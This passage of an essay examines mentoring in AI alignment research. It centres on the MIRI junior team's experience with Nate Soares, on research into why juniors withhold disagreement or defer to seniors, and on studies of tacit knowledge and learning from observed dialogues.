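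The hidden ticks should have helped with the status gap, since a student could express interest in a famous researcher without risking an open refusal. But one user wrote that they would never message their top matches, who were all so much more knowledgeable, for fear of distracting them from useful alignment research. The design may have added to the problem. Newcomers' lists fill up with well-known writers, who probably see few newcomers on their own lists because newcomers have written little that anyone could upvote.

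Two other users said they would gladly talk to almost anyone who came with a topic, but had nothing particular to discuss with any given person, so they left the boxes empty, even for people who had ticked them. They suggested separate levels for "interested" and "enthusiastic". Until a site offers that, a junior researcher will probably do better writing directly to someone with a specific question than waiting for a match.

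The Effective Altruism Forum added LessWrong's dialogue tool in November 2023 for a week of debate about where to donate. For example, the Forum suggested that someone unsure whether to make AI safety their top cause could open a dialogue by asking a partner to help clarify their cruxes. The staff warned that they might remove the tool if few people used it. LessWrong users were still explaining to each other how to start a dialogue in March 2024, so some interest had lasted. It is unclear how often dialogues on either site paired a junior alignment researcher with a senior one.

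## A research team mentored through long conversations, 2022–23

The junior MIRI team that included Thomas Kwa relied mainly on long conversations with Nate Soares to find out whether its work was any good. This put the team in a weaker position than the speakers in the MIRI debates, who were established researchers and could each leave when the talks stopped being useful. Kwa and three teammates described how the conversations with Soares went in a written dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues held in September 2023, and Soares replied after skimming part of it.

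Many of the comments were about Soares's manner. Kwa had wanted to discuss research, so LessWrong's moderators moved those comments to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, where Soares and members of the team gave fuller accounts.

### How the team came to work with Soares

Vivek Hebbar, a junior researcher, had been trying to think concretely about the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Soares recalls that Hebbar's arguments didn't persuade him but were more concrete than most. Hebbar suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but didn't want to give much of his time, so they settled on occasional attention, which Soares called a "sad/grudging shot".

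Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave Hebbar a budget to hire the others. Hebbar, Kwa and Peter Barnett formed the original team in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

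The team talked with Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six. If those weeks had five working days, that averages a little over three hours a week. One commenter put the total at more than 200 hours.

Kwa joined because Hebbar impressed him and because he thought the project had a small chance of a very good result, such as publishing a clear summary of Soares's views, which Kwa thought the MIRI debates had failed to get across. He also hoped that working with Soares would make him much better at alignment research, and he later said this hope came closest to being fulfilled. When his interviewers asked whether the team should have worked without Soares, he said no, because understanding Soares's views was the whole point of the project.

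The team's aim changed over time. According to Barnett, the team began by asking how existing alignment proposals would fail and how to get around the failures. It then tried to understand Soares's view, in which researchers have to understand cognition before they can see how a proposal will fail. By the end, it was looking for basic insights into idealized consequentialism, the kind of goal-directed search that Yudkowsky had described to Ngo. Soares later seemed to think this had been the goal from the start, but Barnett did not remember it that way.

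### Working from two conflicting intuitions

Kwa says that a large part of Soares's method for deconfusion was to find two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it is impossible. The researcher then worked through concrete cases and tried to prove theorems until the conflict was resolved.

One exercise was about free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and does not swerve. Asher feels able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, it seems that Asher could not have. The puzzle looked to Kwa like a confusion about the word "could", and he didn't find it exciting.

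In a later comment, Kwa described the exercise as a way to hold on to both intuitions long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each, which he thought might lead to a new theory of how to make decisions. Someone can instead give "could" two definitions, one for Asher's feeling of being able to swerve and one for what happens when the universe runs forward, and say that each intuition is right under its own definition. If they stop there, they learn nothing from the conflict. In double crux, two people can count it as a success if defining their words ends their disagreement, but someone using Soares's method would still want to know why both intuitions had seemed right.

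Lawrence Chan told Kwa that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had done something similar when they studied how a machine could learn people's goals by watching them. Theorems suggested that nobody can work out a person's goals from behavior alone, yet in practice an observer often gets a good idea of them. The researchers moved on fairly quickly to ordinary theory and experiments. Kwa's team never reached that stage, and he guessed that the other group's problem had been simpler.

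Kwa felt much more competent at examining a pair of intuitions than at finding one. He never learned how Soares came up with pairs, and when teammates shared theirs, he found them "either dumb or inscrutable". This is a good example of tacit judgment, because Soares could demonstrate the skill for hours and Kwa still couldn't say what Soares was doing in his head.

### Gillen's agent

Gillen gave a detailed example of the method's later steps. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. This was a small version of the problem that Kwa thought had caused many alignment proposals to fail.

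Gillen started with an agent that models the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on others. In a made-up example, the agent's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, and its net has an arrow from "heater" to "room temperature". The agent can later replace "heater" with a detailed model of a boiler, pipes and a thermostat. The room temperature variable remains in the net, so the goal still refers to the same thing. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction in which every hypothesis is completely separate from the others, so a goal expressed in terms of one hypothesis has no shared variable to refer to in the next.

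Barnett noticed that the agent seemed unable to plan to gather evidence. In the made-up case, looking at a thermometer doesn't warm the room and helps only because the agent will choose differently after seeing the reading, so the agent has to predict its own future planning. The team tried one patch after another, worked through each in small examples, and found new problems every time.

This led them to questions that MIRI had studied years before, such as how an agent can trust the decisions of a future version of itself that knows more. Gillen said that the exercise produced no insights new to other people and left plenty of problems unsolved. But he understood the earlier work much better afterward, because his team had run into the reasons for it by accident.

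His main difficulty was making the model concrete. Potential problems seemed small and easy to patch until he wrote down a tiny version and tried to patch them. That version had to be simple enough to work through on paper but still capture the original worry. Most versions were sketches that the team could have programmed but didn't.

Once the model was on paper, the team could look for the flaw in it without waiting for Soares. Teammates could ask what the agent would do in a particular case and work out the answer together. Soares was more useful for judging whether the model was worth building, which the team could not work out on paper.

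### What the team gained and what it lost

Gillen said he had learned more in the previous six months than at any other time in his life. He especially valued Soares's help in the last few months, when Soares pointed out where the team's research was going wrong and taught them warning signs of similar mistakes. But he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems had slowed it by a factor of about two.

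Hebbar wrote only briefly. He was still working on a research direction he had started around the end of June 2023 and said it definitely wouldn't have existed without Soares's mentoring.

Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment. He could now explain, to some extent, why Soares would expect a given proposal to fail, and he doubted that anyone could learn this from MIRI's published work alone. After his debates with Yudkowsky, Ngo had similarly suggested inhabiting an opponent's view deeply enough to reproduce its conclusions. At the time of the dialogue, Barnett was stepping back to work out what he himself believed. Kwa also distinguished understanding a view from agreeing with it. Soares's original post on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague to Kwa and now felt natural to him, but he gave it less than an 80% chance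 of being basically true.

Kwa was the most critical of the four. He had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares was trying to teach, but he found the output underwhelming and the process frustrating. He complained of a severe lack of feedback loops, so the team rarely got a clear result it could use to correct its next attempt. Gillen found it odd that Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, since they were there to learn how to turn vague confusions into concrete ones. Kwa replied that people learning a skill should practice on tasks where they succeed at least half the time, and that the team was not close to this.

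The team also lost time to misunderstandings with Soares. Kwa once asked him what research he would approve of outside the main direction, and together they thought of two projects. One was to build a system with understandable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. The other was to understand how neural networks perform style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he didn't see their relevance and had only thought they might not be totally useless if Kwa felt excited by them. Barnett said the team often lost several months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and thought this should have been avoidable.

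The conversations were also hard on some of the team. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach, and that this taught the team to voice less disagreement. Kwa disagreed with Soares on many points and thought Soares could probably persuade him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to raise them all, and expected Soares to despair and stop talking to him if he did. Kwa censored himself even though he wanted to be corrected and Soares had hours to do it, so Soares could not have known which of Kwa's objections he could answer.

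Barnett gave a similar account in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. He said that Soares sometimes answered a question with a long speech that made the person feel stupid for asking, or responded to the least intelligent version of the question. Barnett admitted that many of the questions were confused, but he would expect that from people trying to work out which questions make sense. He thought Soares could have given almost exactly the same feedback without hurting anyone. He also recalled that conversations about anything other than alignment were often fun and kind. He was still grateful for the mentoring and would probably join the project again.

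Gillen did not share this reaction. He thought Soares had been about as respectful as Kwa, though he added that he seemed unusually compatible with Soares's style.

### Soares's replies

Soares thought the dialogue left out how reluctantly he had become a mentor. In his view, that reluctance explained many of the mentoring's faults, which would otherwise look like avoidable mistakes. He also objected that his own hopes were not driving the project. Kwa had joined to learn how Soares thought, while Soares believed he was giving limited help to a project of Hebbar's. Barnett had some sympathy with this, saying that the team gradually came to expect mentoring that Soares had never really agreed to. Because the team kept requesting meetings, Soares assumed they were willing to put up with the communication difficulties.

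Soares also remembered the discussion of small projects differently. He recalled that Kwa kept asking how to learn abstract skills by studying a small language model, and that he replied that this would be nice, but he didn't see how it would work. He told Kwa to go ahead if Kwa felt there was something to learn, because he wanted to teach, among other things, how to follow one's own curiosity and learn from the results. When Kwa reported that the project had felt fake, Soares answered that he would be doing such experiments himself if he saw a way to solve alignment with them.

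The two versions are compatible, because Soares gave permission and Kwa took it for approval. A student who has asked what the mentor would approve of can easily make this mistake. Soares could have prevented it by saying how likely he thought the project was to teach Kwa anything, or Kwa could have asked him.

Soares largely agreed with the team's description of the distress. He wrote that an onlooker would have seen someone who "seemed sad and pained", spoke quietly, struggled to find words, talked in annoying parables, and gave the impression that he didn't expect any of it to work. Soares distinguished this despair from the frustration he had shown in a research conversation with Alex Turner in July 2022, when he raised his voice and was mean. He could not recall treating Hebbar's team that way, which he took as a sign of improvement, but he accepted that despair could be unpleasant for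 the other person too.

He did not think he should hide how little hope he had. He thought academics who find a colleague's work hopeless tend to lie about how much hope they have, or persuade themselves to have more, and he was unwilling to do either. He mostly avoided conversations he expected to be hopeless, but sometimes he guessed wrong or let people talk him into one.

He also thought the difficulties in these conversations were symmetric, with each side violating norms that the other considered basic. But he said that his seniority gave him "an asymmetric burden of responsibility" for making a conversation go well, and that this was why he apologized when one went badly instead of criticizing the other person.

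Soares accepted some blame for not preparing the team. He remembered taking Hebbar for a long walk and listing the ways he might be unpleasant to work with. Hebbar only faintly remembered this but trusted Soares's account. Soares had assumed that Hebbar would warn the people he hired and never checked, which he later called silly. The hires had begun by joining Hebbar's calls, and over several months Soares drifted into giving feedback on everyone's work, so there was never an obvious moment to warn them.

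Soares had also written a handbook on communicating with him, which described his common failures and offered other ways to talk. Kwa said the team asked for advice and was given the handbook by someone who knew Soares. Nobody on the team asked to use the alternatives, and Soares concluded that such documents helped less than he had hoped. He had more success with some people by lying down on the floor. The team's failure to ask for an alternative is weak evidence against the handbook, because people who are afraid to disagree with a mentor may also be afraid to ask him to talk differently.

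### Several causes at once

Nobody can tell from one team how much each of these problems mattered. Lucassen and Larsen did not add their own accounts, and nobody tested what the other four had learned. Kwa noted that the field had gained more concrete research directions during the year, so he couldn't credit all his progress to the project.

The four accounts also cover different periods. Kwa worked full time only until March 2023 and quarter time after that. Barnett says that around June the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began to learn specific research methods. Gillen had arrived in May, when his teammates could already tell him about the communication problems, and Hebbar's direction dates from late June. The two most favorable accounts therefore draw heavily on months when Kwa was mostly absent. Kwa also said that Hebbar and Gillen had more meetings with Soares than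 he did. Perhaps the mentoring improved over time, or it worked better with more contact, or people who got on well with Soares sought more meetings with him.

The spacing of the meetings probably did some harm. A student who misunderstood Soares on a Friday could build on the mistake for five weeks before the next round of talks. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that this would be a greater burden on him. An hour a week would have taken less than a third of the time they spent talking, so the extra burden presumably came from the interruptions. But the schedule can't fully explain a misunderstanding that lasted for months, since the team would probably have met Soares at least once in that time. To clear it up, Kwa would also have needed a reason to ask whether the side projects were worth doing, or Soares would have needed a reason to mention it.

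Soares also withheld much of what he believed. According to Kwa, Soares thought most of his detailed models were too close to ideas that could make AI more capable, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefit of sharing them to outweigh the risk. He expected that good researchers could do well without them. Barnett suspected that Soares also kept quiet about the project's direction to test whether the team had the research taste to find it independently. Kwa thought the team would more likely have succeeded with full access, but was not sure.

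Secrecy also limited the outside criticism the team received. Its members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project. They often couldn't tell whether their own ideas came from his, so they had a strong reason to share nothing. Soares later said he had meant them to follow Hebbar's judgment on this, not his. Near the end, they described their work to a researcher outside the project, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The most important problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to give it much chance of easy discoveries. Gillen, however, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable.

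Kwa came to believe that general research skill is real and takes years to build, and he would now advise anyone in his position to get a few years of research experience first. The problems were extremely hard, which helps explain why the team kept abandoning lines of work. Hebbar was more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems. He pointed out that someone can understand an informal problem well enough to work on it without being able to convey that understanding to anyone else. So two students could spend the same four hours with Soares and leave with very different amounts to work on.

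Soares's manner is hard to separate from the difficulty of the work. One commenter imagined a student who proposes an idea and a mentor who points out a flaw and says it is an example of a general problem. The student patches the flaw, and the mentor says the general problem remains. The student replies that the patch works and that solving such cases one by one seems like progress. The mentor, who has had this conversation many times, asks the student to skip ahead to the general problem, and the student feels dismissed. A gentler mentor would still have to say that the patch missed the point. But the student needs to be able to answer that the general problem doesn't exist, and Kwa's account suggests he often kept such answers to himself.

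MIRI's new research manager, Lisa Thiergart, later announced that Soares no longer managed any staff and that she would manage new research staff by default. Anyone who wanted Soares as a manager would first read accounts like these, talk to people who had worked with him, and receive his handbook. They would then start with a trial period and could switch managers if it went badly.

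## Why junior researchers hold back disagreement

Thomas Kwa kept many of his disagreements with Nate Soares to himself, so a transcript of their meetings would not have shown them. When a student tells a mentor "I see, I'll drop it", the mentor can't tell whether the student has changed their mind. Psychologists have studied withheld disagreement in offices, aircraft and laboratory groups, but hardly at all in alignment research.

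### What a student's agreement can mean

Suppose a mentor says that the student's three-month project will fail because advanced AI systems will rebuild their concepts, and the student gives in. The argument may have persuaded the student, who could now explain it to someone else and say what would refute it. Double crux is meant to produce this kind of agreement, but even persuasion can mislead the pair, because a mentor who has had the same argument twenty times can quickly answer most objections, and the student may not think of a good reply until the next morning.

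A student who defers changes their belief only because of who is speaking. In the made-up figures for this project, the student gave the claim about stable concepts 80% and the mentor gave it 10%. If the student adopts the mentor's 10%, the student's estimate that the project is worthwhile falls from 76% to 27%, not far from the mentor's 17%. The pair seem to have resolved their double crux, but neither has learned anything about concepts. If the mentor then treats the student's new opinion as support, the mentor becomes more confident even though the student is only repeating the mentor's view.

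Some students only pretend to agree. They still think the project is worth doing, but expect to lose the mentor's goodwill or a recommendation if they argue for it. This does the most damage when the mentor asks for a crux. The student may disagree because the mentor's whole picture of advanced AI seems wrong, but name a safer crux, such as whether the method would run on computers the group can afford. The pair then spend an hour discussing computing costs, and the student's opinion of the project doesn't change. The usual check, in which each person imagines the crux settled both ways, doesn't help, because the student can give a false answer to that too.

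Other students stay silent to save the mentor's time. They assume that their objection has a well-known answer and that an hour of the mentor's work matters more than clearing up their confusion. The mentor then believes that the two of them have listed all their cruxes when one is missing. A gentler manner won't fix this, because these students aren't afraid of the mentor, but setting aside ten minutes for basic questions might. Students are sometimes right to keep quiet, for instance when a textbook would answer the question, but newcomers have trouble telling which questions those are.

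*The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, a review of research on group decisions, suggests one reason students may be tempted to offer safe cruxes. Groups prefer to discuss what every member already knows, perhaps because people who mention shared facts seem more capable to each other. Leaders and experts have less need to impress anyone, so they bring up more of what only they know. A student who repeats an objection from the mentor's own essays likewise looks well informed, while a new objection might look like a misunderstanding.

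### How often people stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of this group could discuss a specific task or project but not wider problems in the organization.

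This is mildly encouraging for mentoring, since much of the conversation is about a specific project. But disputes over conceptual projects often lead back to the mentor's general views, and 22.5% of the interviewees had kept quiet when they disagreed with company decisions or a boss's position.

The reason interviewees gave most often for not speaking up was their own inexperience or low rank (32.5%). Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" and an organization closed to criticism from subordinates each came up in 30% of interviews. Some interviewees also feared damaging a relationship (27.5%), thought that speaking up would change nothing (25%) or feared punishment (22.5%).

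Milliken and colleagues think people fear labels because a label changes how others interpret what a person does next. If coworkers regard someone as a troublemaker, they may take a request for clarification as an attempt to cause trouble. Similarly, an alignment mentor who believed that a student "doesn't get it" could treat each new objection as further proof.

One interviewee became cautious after senior managers reacted to his ideas as if he were crazy. Some learned to stay silent by watching what happened to other people. One woman never raised her concern because she knew how the boss had answered somebody else. A mentor who reacts badly to one student's question may therefore silence the rest of the group.

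The 85% figure counts people who had ever felt unable to speak, not how often they felt that way, and the interviewers specifically asked for such occasions. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, came closer to a rate. They surveyed 1,751 airline crew members and found that crew stayed silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up. Silence was most common among first officers, who rank below the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew. They feared damaging relationships and being punished, and also mentioned operational pressure. Of these reasons, operational pressure is the closest to a student's wish to save a mentor's time, which is not among the eight kinds of reason that Milliken and colleagues list.

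A student who says nothing about a flaw in a research plan risks only some months of work and may never find out that the flaw was real, whereas a crew member who keeps quiet about a hazard may be in danger too.

People can be wrong about why they kept quiet, so experiments are useful alongside surveys. According to NYU Stern, a business school, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They concluded that feeling they had little power relative to others was a key cause of people's silence.

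Doctoral students are a closer match for junior alignment researchers, because one supervisor may control both their training and their references. *Understanding the mental health of doctoral researchers*, a review of earlier studies, includes several accounts of students who put up with poor supervision. One student wanted to improve her English, but her supervisor spoke to her only in Chinese, and she respected him too much to object. The researcher who described her case thought such silence might have less to do with culture than with power.

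In April 2026, *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organizations to complete an anonymous four-minute survey. The survey was meant to find out what they withhold, such as technical disagreements or basic questions, and whether they do so to protect their reputation, because they lack confidence, or to avoid wasting senior people's time. The answers would help to distinguish pretending to agree from staying silent to save time, but no results seem to be public. The post also told potential respondents that 85% of employees in the 2003 study had withheld important information for fear of social consequences. That overstates the finding, since employees gave other reasons too, and it might have encouraged respondents to report withholding things themselves.

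AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers very accurately predicted what their community thought of various technical research directions. This suggests that most of them weren't hiding their opinions, since their colleagues should have guessed badly if they were. But a student can know what the field thinks on average and still conceal an objection to one of their mentor's arguments. Widespread deference to the same few people would also make opinions easy to predict.

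### Whether writing reduces the effect of status

A student who finds it hard to contradict a mentor in person might find it easier by email. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) tested this idea with groups of one high-status and three low-status members, who made some decisions face to face and comparable ones by email. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion, especially when the task fell within that person's expertise. That member was also more often the "first advocate", the first to argue for a particular choice, and first advocates had more influence than people who spoke later. Over email, participation was more equal. To the researchers' surprise, low-status members were sometimes first advocates too, which made influence more equal.

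In *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993), Weisband, Schneider and Connolly expected a similar result from three-person groups but did not find it. When members knew each other's status, communicating by computer seemed to magnify social cues rather than reduce them. In the three experiments they reported in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), status differences persisted both in person and online. They suggested that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, affect participation and influence more than the medium does.

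The two teams' results conflict, and the later team's are probably the better guide to mentoring, because a student always knows who the mentor is. A mentor shouldn't assume that a student who is timid in meetings will be frank in an email. The finding about first advocates may be more useful, since mentors can let the student speak first in any medium.

Being new to a group may also reduce a person's influence, regardless of rank. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported on a June 2026 paper by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues, who studied 370 three-person teams in a text chatroom. Two members talked for five minutes before the third joined. The three then had ten minutes to choose one of four job applicants. Their shared notes made the best applicant look like the worst, and only one member had the extra facts that corrected this. Teams chose correctly 28.7% of the time when one of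 the original pair had those facts, compared with 15% when the newcomer did. In an earlier test, 75% of people who saw all the facts chose correctly.

Phlegar and colleagues also randomly told members that they had scored at the 40th or 80th percentile on a fake test of insight. Teams succeeded 23.5% of the time when a member given the high score had the extra facts and 16.0% when a member given the low score did, but the data were also consistent with no true difference. A score on an unfamiliar test is a much weaker form of status than a mentor's reputation. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, so the newcomer result needs repeating.

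Either the newcomers said too little or the others paid too little attention, and both can happen in mentoring. Newcomers with the extra facts reported more conflict over the task than newcomers without them, which suggests that at least some tried to make their case. A mentor who gets a student to speak still has to consider what the student says.

### Whether beginners should defer

*Dangers of deference*, an essay from September 2022, accepts that people often have to rely on others who know more. Its main objection is that people who copy an opinion don't get the detail that produced it, so they can't act on it well or revise it correctly. For example, a student may avoid a family of training methods because a mentor said those methods would fail when concepts shift. If somebody then finds a way to keep a few important concepts stable, the student doesn't know whether the advice still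 applies. The essay also argues that people who expect to defer have less reason to look for information.

People may defer to opinions that nobody holds, because they infer someone's beliefs from what that person does, as adamShimi's circle did with MIRI's mathematical research.

Deference can also cause an information cascade, in which observers count the same evidence several times. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds on a claim and triples the odds against it for each researcher who doubts it, treating their judgments as independent. One doubter lowers the outsider's estimate to 25%, and four lower it to about 1%. But if three of the four are students who copied the fourth, their mentor, the outsider has heard only one independent judgment and should have stopped at 25%.

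One commenter took nearly the opposite view in an online discussion of MATS, the training program that two members of Soares's team came from. The commenter thought naive opinions spread partly because beginners learn too much from each other and too little from experienced people. If the field is making any progress, the commenter argued, some people must know more than newcomers, and newcomers should at first expect to learn from them and defer to them. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and who did not see deference as bad.

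MATS replied that the field would fill with overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes if nobody absorbed the experts' views, but would get stuck in its current assumptions if everybody absorbed them and stopped there. It therefore selects people partly for their ability to learn how their mentors think, then gives them ways to question their assumptions and debate with peers.

The commenter's argument depends on the field making progress, but conceptual alignment researchers have few ways to test whether it is. Outsiders do little to make up for the lack of tests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system for training, funding and publishing outside academia.

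A senior person's reputation may also come partly from rank itself. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* describes an experiment in which student aviators read identical biographies of two colleagues, one labeled a pilot and the other a copilot, and rated the pilot as more competent.

But beginners who think for themselves also have opinions that nobody has tested, and they haven't watched earlier proposals fail. Carlsmith's remarks about philosophers suggest that mentors judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. If so, a student has good reason to take a mentor's objection seriously before fully understanding it, but much less reason to copy the mentor's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

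A commenter under *Dangers of deference* proposed that people exploring a field should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trusted was confident of a surprising claim, this commenter made a note to study what that person had studied, rather than adopting the claim. This seems right for conceptual alignment, because the student benefits from the mentor's experience and still has to find the reasons. But it is slow, so a student can do it for only a few questions at a time.

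*Tools for deferring gracefully*, a follow-up from November 2025, accepts this limit. It recommends choosing one question every month or year to start studying in depth, and being open about deferring on the rest. People should say when they might be deferring, and give the probability they would have held before hearing other people's opinions. They can also name a crux about the expert, such as a visible error in an important argument, that would make them stop trusting that person on the topic. In mentoring, a student could say, "I'd have said 80%, but I'm going with your 10%," and the mentor would know that the crux was still unsettled.

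The follow-up's author has mentored many newcomers, including at MIRI and MATS, and often watched them go around workshops asking experts what to work on. The author tried to make them see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but "never really figured out how". Warnings about deference may therefore do little unless mentors also change how they run their conversations.

### Remedies

Nobody seems to have tested any remedy on alignment mentors and their students, so the evidence comes from other groups. The simplest option is for both people to write down their answers before either hears the other's. In *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre, 2022), 17 student pilots decided in 50 landing scenarios whether to land or abandon the approach, first alone and then with an experienced airline captain. The captain followed a script that called for landing in all but the most extreme cases,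 and the students took more risks when deciding with him. The researchers could detect this because they had each student's earlier choices. A mentor who always speaks first has no independent answer from the student to compare with the later one. The study was small, and since the students always decided alone first, practice may also have made them bolder.

Together with the influence of first advocates, this is a fairly good reason to try separate written answers. They should help most with deference, because they record what the student thought before the discussion. They help less with pretended agreement, since a student can still write what the mentor wants to read. Students often know what that is before the meeting, because many senior alignment researchers have published their views.

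Anonymous questions give more protection. Times Higher Education's *Mental health, supervisory issues 'taboo' for PhD students* reports on Australian researchers who compared anonymous and signed posts by doctoral students, including almost 8,000 questions from one website. Problems with supervisors were the most common topic that students avoided discussing openly. But these students were asking strangers. A mentor with three students will often recognize who wrote a question from its wording, and can't look for a crux with someone who has to stay hidden. Anonymous questions make more sense for a program with dozens of students. They may also help students who worry about wasting a mentor's time, because one answer serves everyone who had the same question.

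A neutral facilitator can ask the mentor to summarize the student's view, which the student may not dare to do. There is little evidence that this helps. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk used moderators but had no comparison group without them. A facilitator also can't change who writes the student's reference. To be useful, a facilitator would need to know the subject well enough to notice a safe crux and not depend on the mentor for work. In a small field, few people will meet both conditions.

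A second mentor makes the student less dependent on the first and lets them try out an objection in private. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, found that people with a minority view had more influence in online groups when members could also talk privately. Soares's team heard objections from an outsider near the end that a second mentor might have raised months earlier.

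Two mentors can also pull a student in different directions. In *The experience of disagreement between students and supervisors in PhD education*, Gunnarsson, Jonasson and Billhult (2013) interviewed nine supervisors and seven PhD students and identified five kinds of experience, one of which was having to mediate. The second mentor should preferably come from a different research group, since mentors who learned their views from the same source may give the student the same opinion.

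## What readers can learn from transcripts of experts reasoning

A student who is afraid to contradict a mentor can still read a published argument between two experts, and can be confused by it or disagree with it without consequences. Reading how an expert argues may also teach judgment that the expert's conclusions do not. A student who reads an exchange in which a mentor finds the weak step in a proposal may be able to find the weak step in the next one themselves, whereas hearing only that the proposal will fail teaches them just about that proposal.

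*The Vicarious Learner*, by McKendree, Dineen and colleagues, similarly proposes that students in general learn their discipline's characteristic ways of talking through dialogue, and that they can learn by observing other people's dialogues as well as by taking part. But someone can learn to talk like an alignment researcher without getting better at judging proposals.

### What laser builders could not learn from paper

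The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and a mentor's tacit judgment is one example. If good judgment in alignment is mostly tacit, a student may not be able to learn it by reading.

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. The equipment cost only about £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins could clearly tell whether the knowledge had been passed on, because a copy either worked or didn't.

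Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted on *Collins*, a web page about his work, reports that no scientist built a working laser using only published or other written sources. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded if their informant was a "middle man". A student who learns a mentor's arguments from the mentor's other students may have the same problem.

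Collins thought the laser example was relevant to conceptual research, even though such research needs no equipment, because he believed that all knowledge depends partly on rules that nobody has stated. Someone who can solve equations knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem, but no algebra teacher lists every such rule. Collins offered the laser as an illustration for theoretical science too, though he admitted that he did not know how to study the development of theoretical concepts directly. He expressed a similar view decades later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), saying that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate pieces of information.

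Much of the work in conceptual research is arguing, so a transcript of an argument shows researchers doing part of their job. This makes it different from written instructions. A paper about a laser, for example, describes the finished device but doesn't show anyone building one.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they meet, and a transcript could preserve some of them better than others. Experts sometimes do something important without realizing that it matters, and a visitor to their laboratory copies the habit. A careful reader might do the same, because a transcript includes steps that the expert would not have thought to describe in an essay. Experts may also not know what a learner needs to hear, and the learner may not know what to ask. A transcript helps with this only if another speaker happens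 to ask the question that the reader needed answered.

The other kinds of knowledge are harder to learn from a transcript. Some things have to be pointed to or demonstrated. Some abilities, such as forming acceptable sentences in one's native language, come only from long apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Experts may also conceal their methods, as Yudkowsky did in the MIRI debates when he thought an explanation might help people build dangerous AI. Even when experts are frank, a transcript leaves out the replies they considered and rejected, which might be the most useful part for a student.

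Collins's research is therefore stronger evidence against learning judgment from essays and summaries than against learning it from transcripts. But it gives some reason to expect that a reader will miss a lot that a student in the room would pick up.

### Watching other students learn

Educational psychologists have tested whether people learn from dialogues they take no part in. Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008), in *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively*, compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. An experienced instructor taught ten students one at a time, and the researchers filmed the lessons. Ten pairs of other students each watched one of the films while trying to solve the same three problems. Another ten pairs worked on the problems with a text but no film. The remaining students worked alone, with either a film or a text.

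*Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively* (Chi and Roy, 2006), a short early report on the study, gives the students' average scores for deep knowledge, adjusted for their prior knowledge.

| How students learned | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| With a tutor | 62.1% |
| Watching a lesson in pairs | 59.5% |
| Working in pairs with a text | 50.9% |
| Watching a lesson alone | 43.5% |
| Studying a text alone | 41.1% |

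Pairs who watched a lesson did about as well as the tutored students, and both groups did significantly better than everyone else. Students who watched alone did hardly better than those who studied alone. This is discouraging for learning from transcripts, since people usually read alone.

Among the students who watched alone, those who often stopped or replayed the tape and wrote on a board averaged 54.2%. The more passive ones averaged 37.7%, which was lower than the average for students who had only a text. Chi and Roy sorted these students by what they had chosen to do, so the active ones may have been more motivated. They thought differences in activity might also explain why earlier studies of learning by observation conflicted.

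In that study, every film showed a student having a lesson. Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014), in *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, tested whether observers would learn as much from a lecture. The participants were 50 undergraduates studying how molecules spread through a liquid, a topic that students often misunderstand. Ten students had individual lessons, ten pairs watched those lessons, and ten pairs watched the same five tutors explain the same material to the camera. Every pair could pause the video and had a workbook of problems to discuss and answer together.

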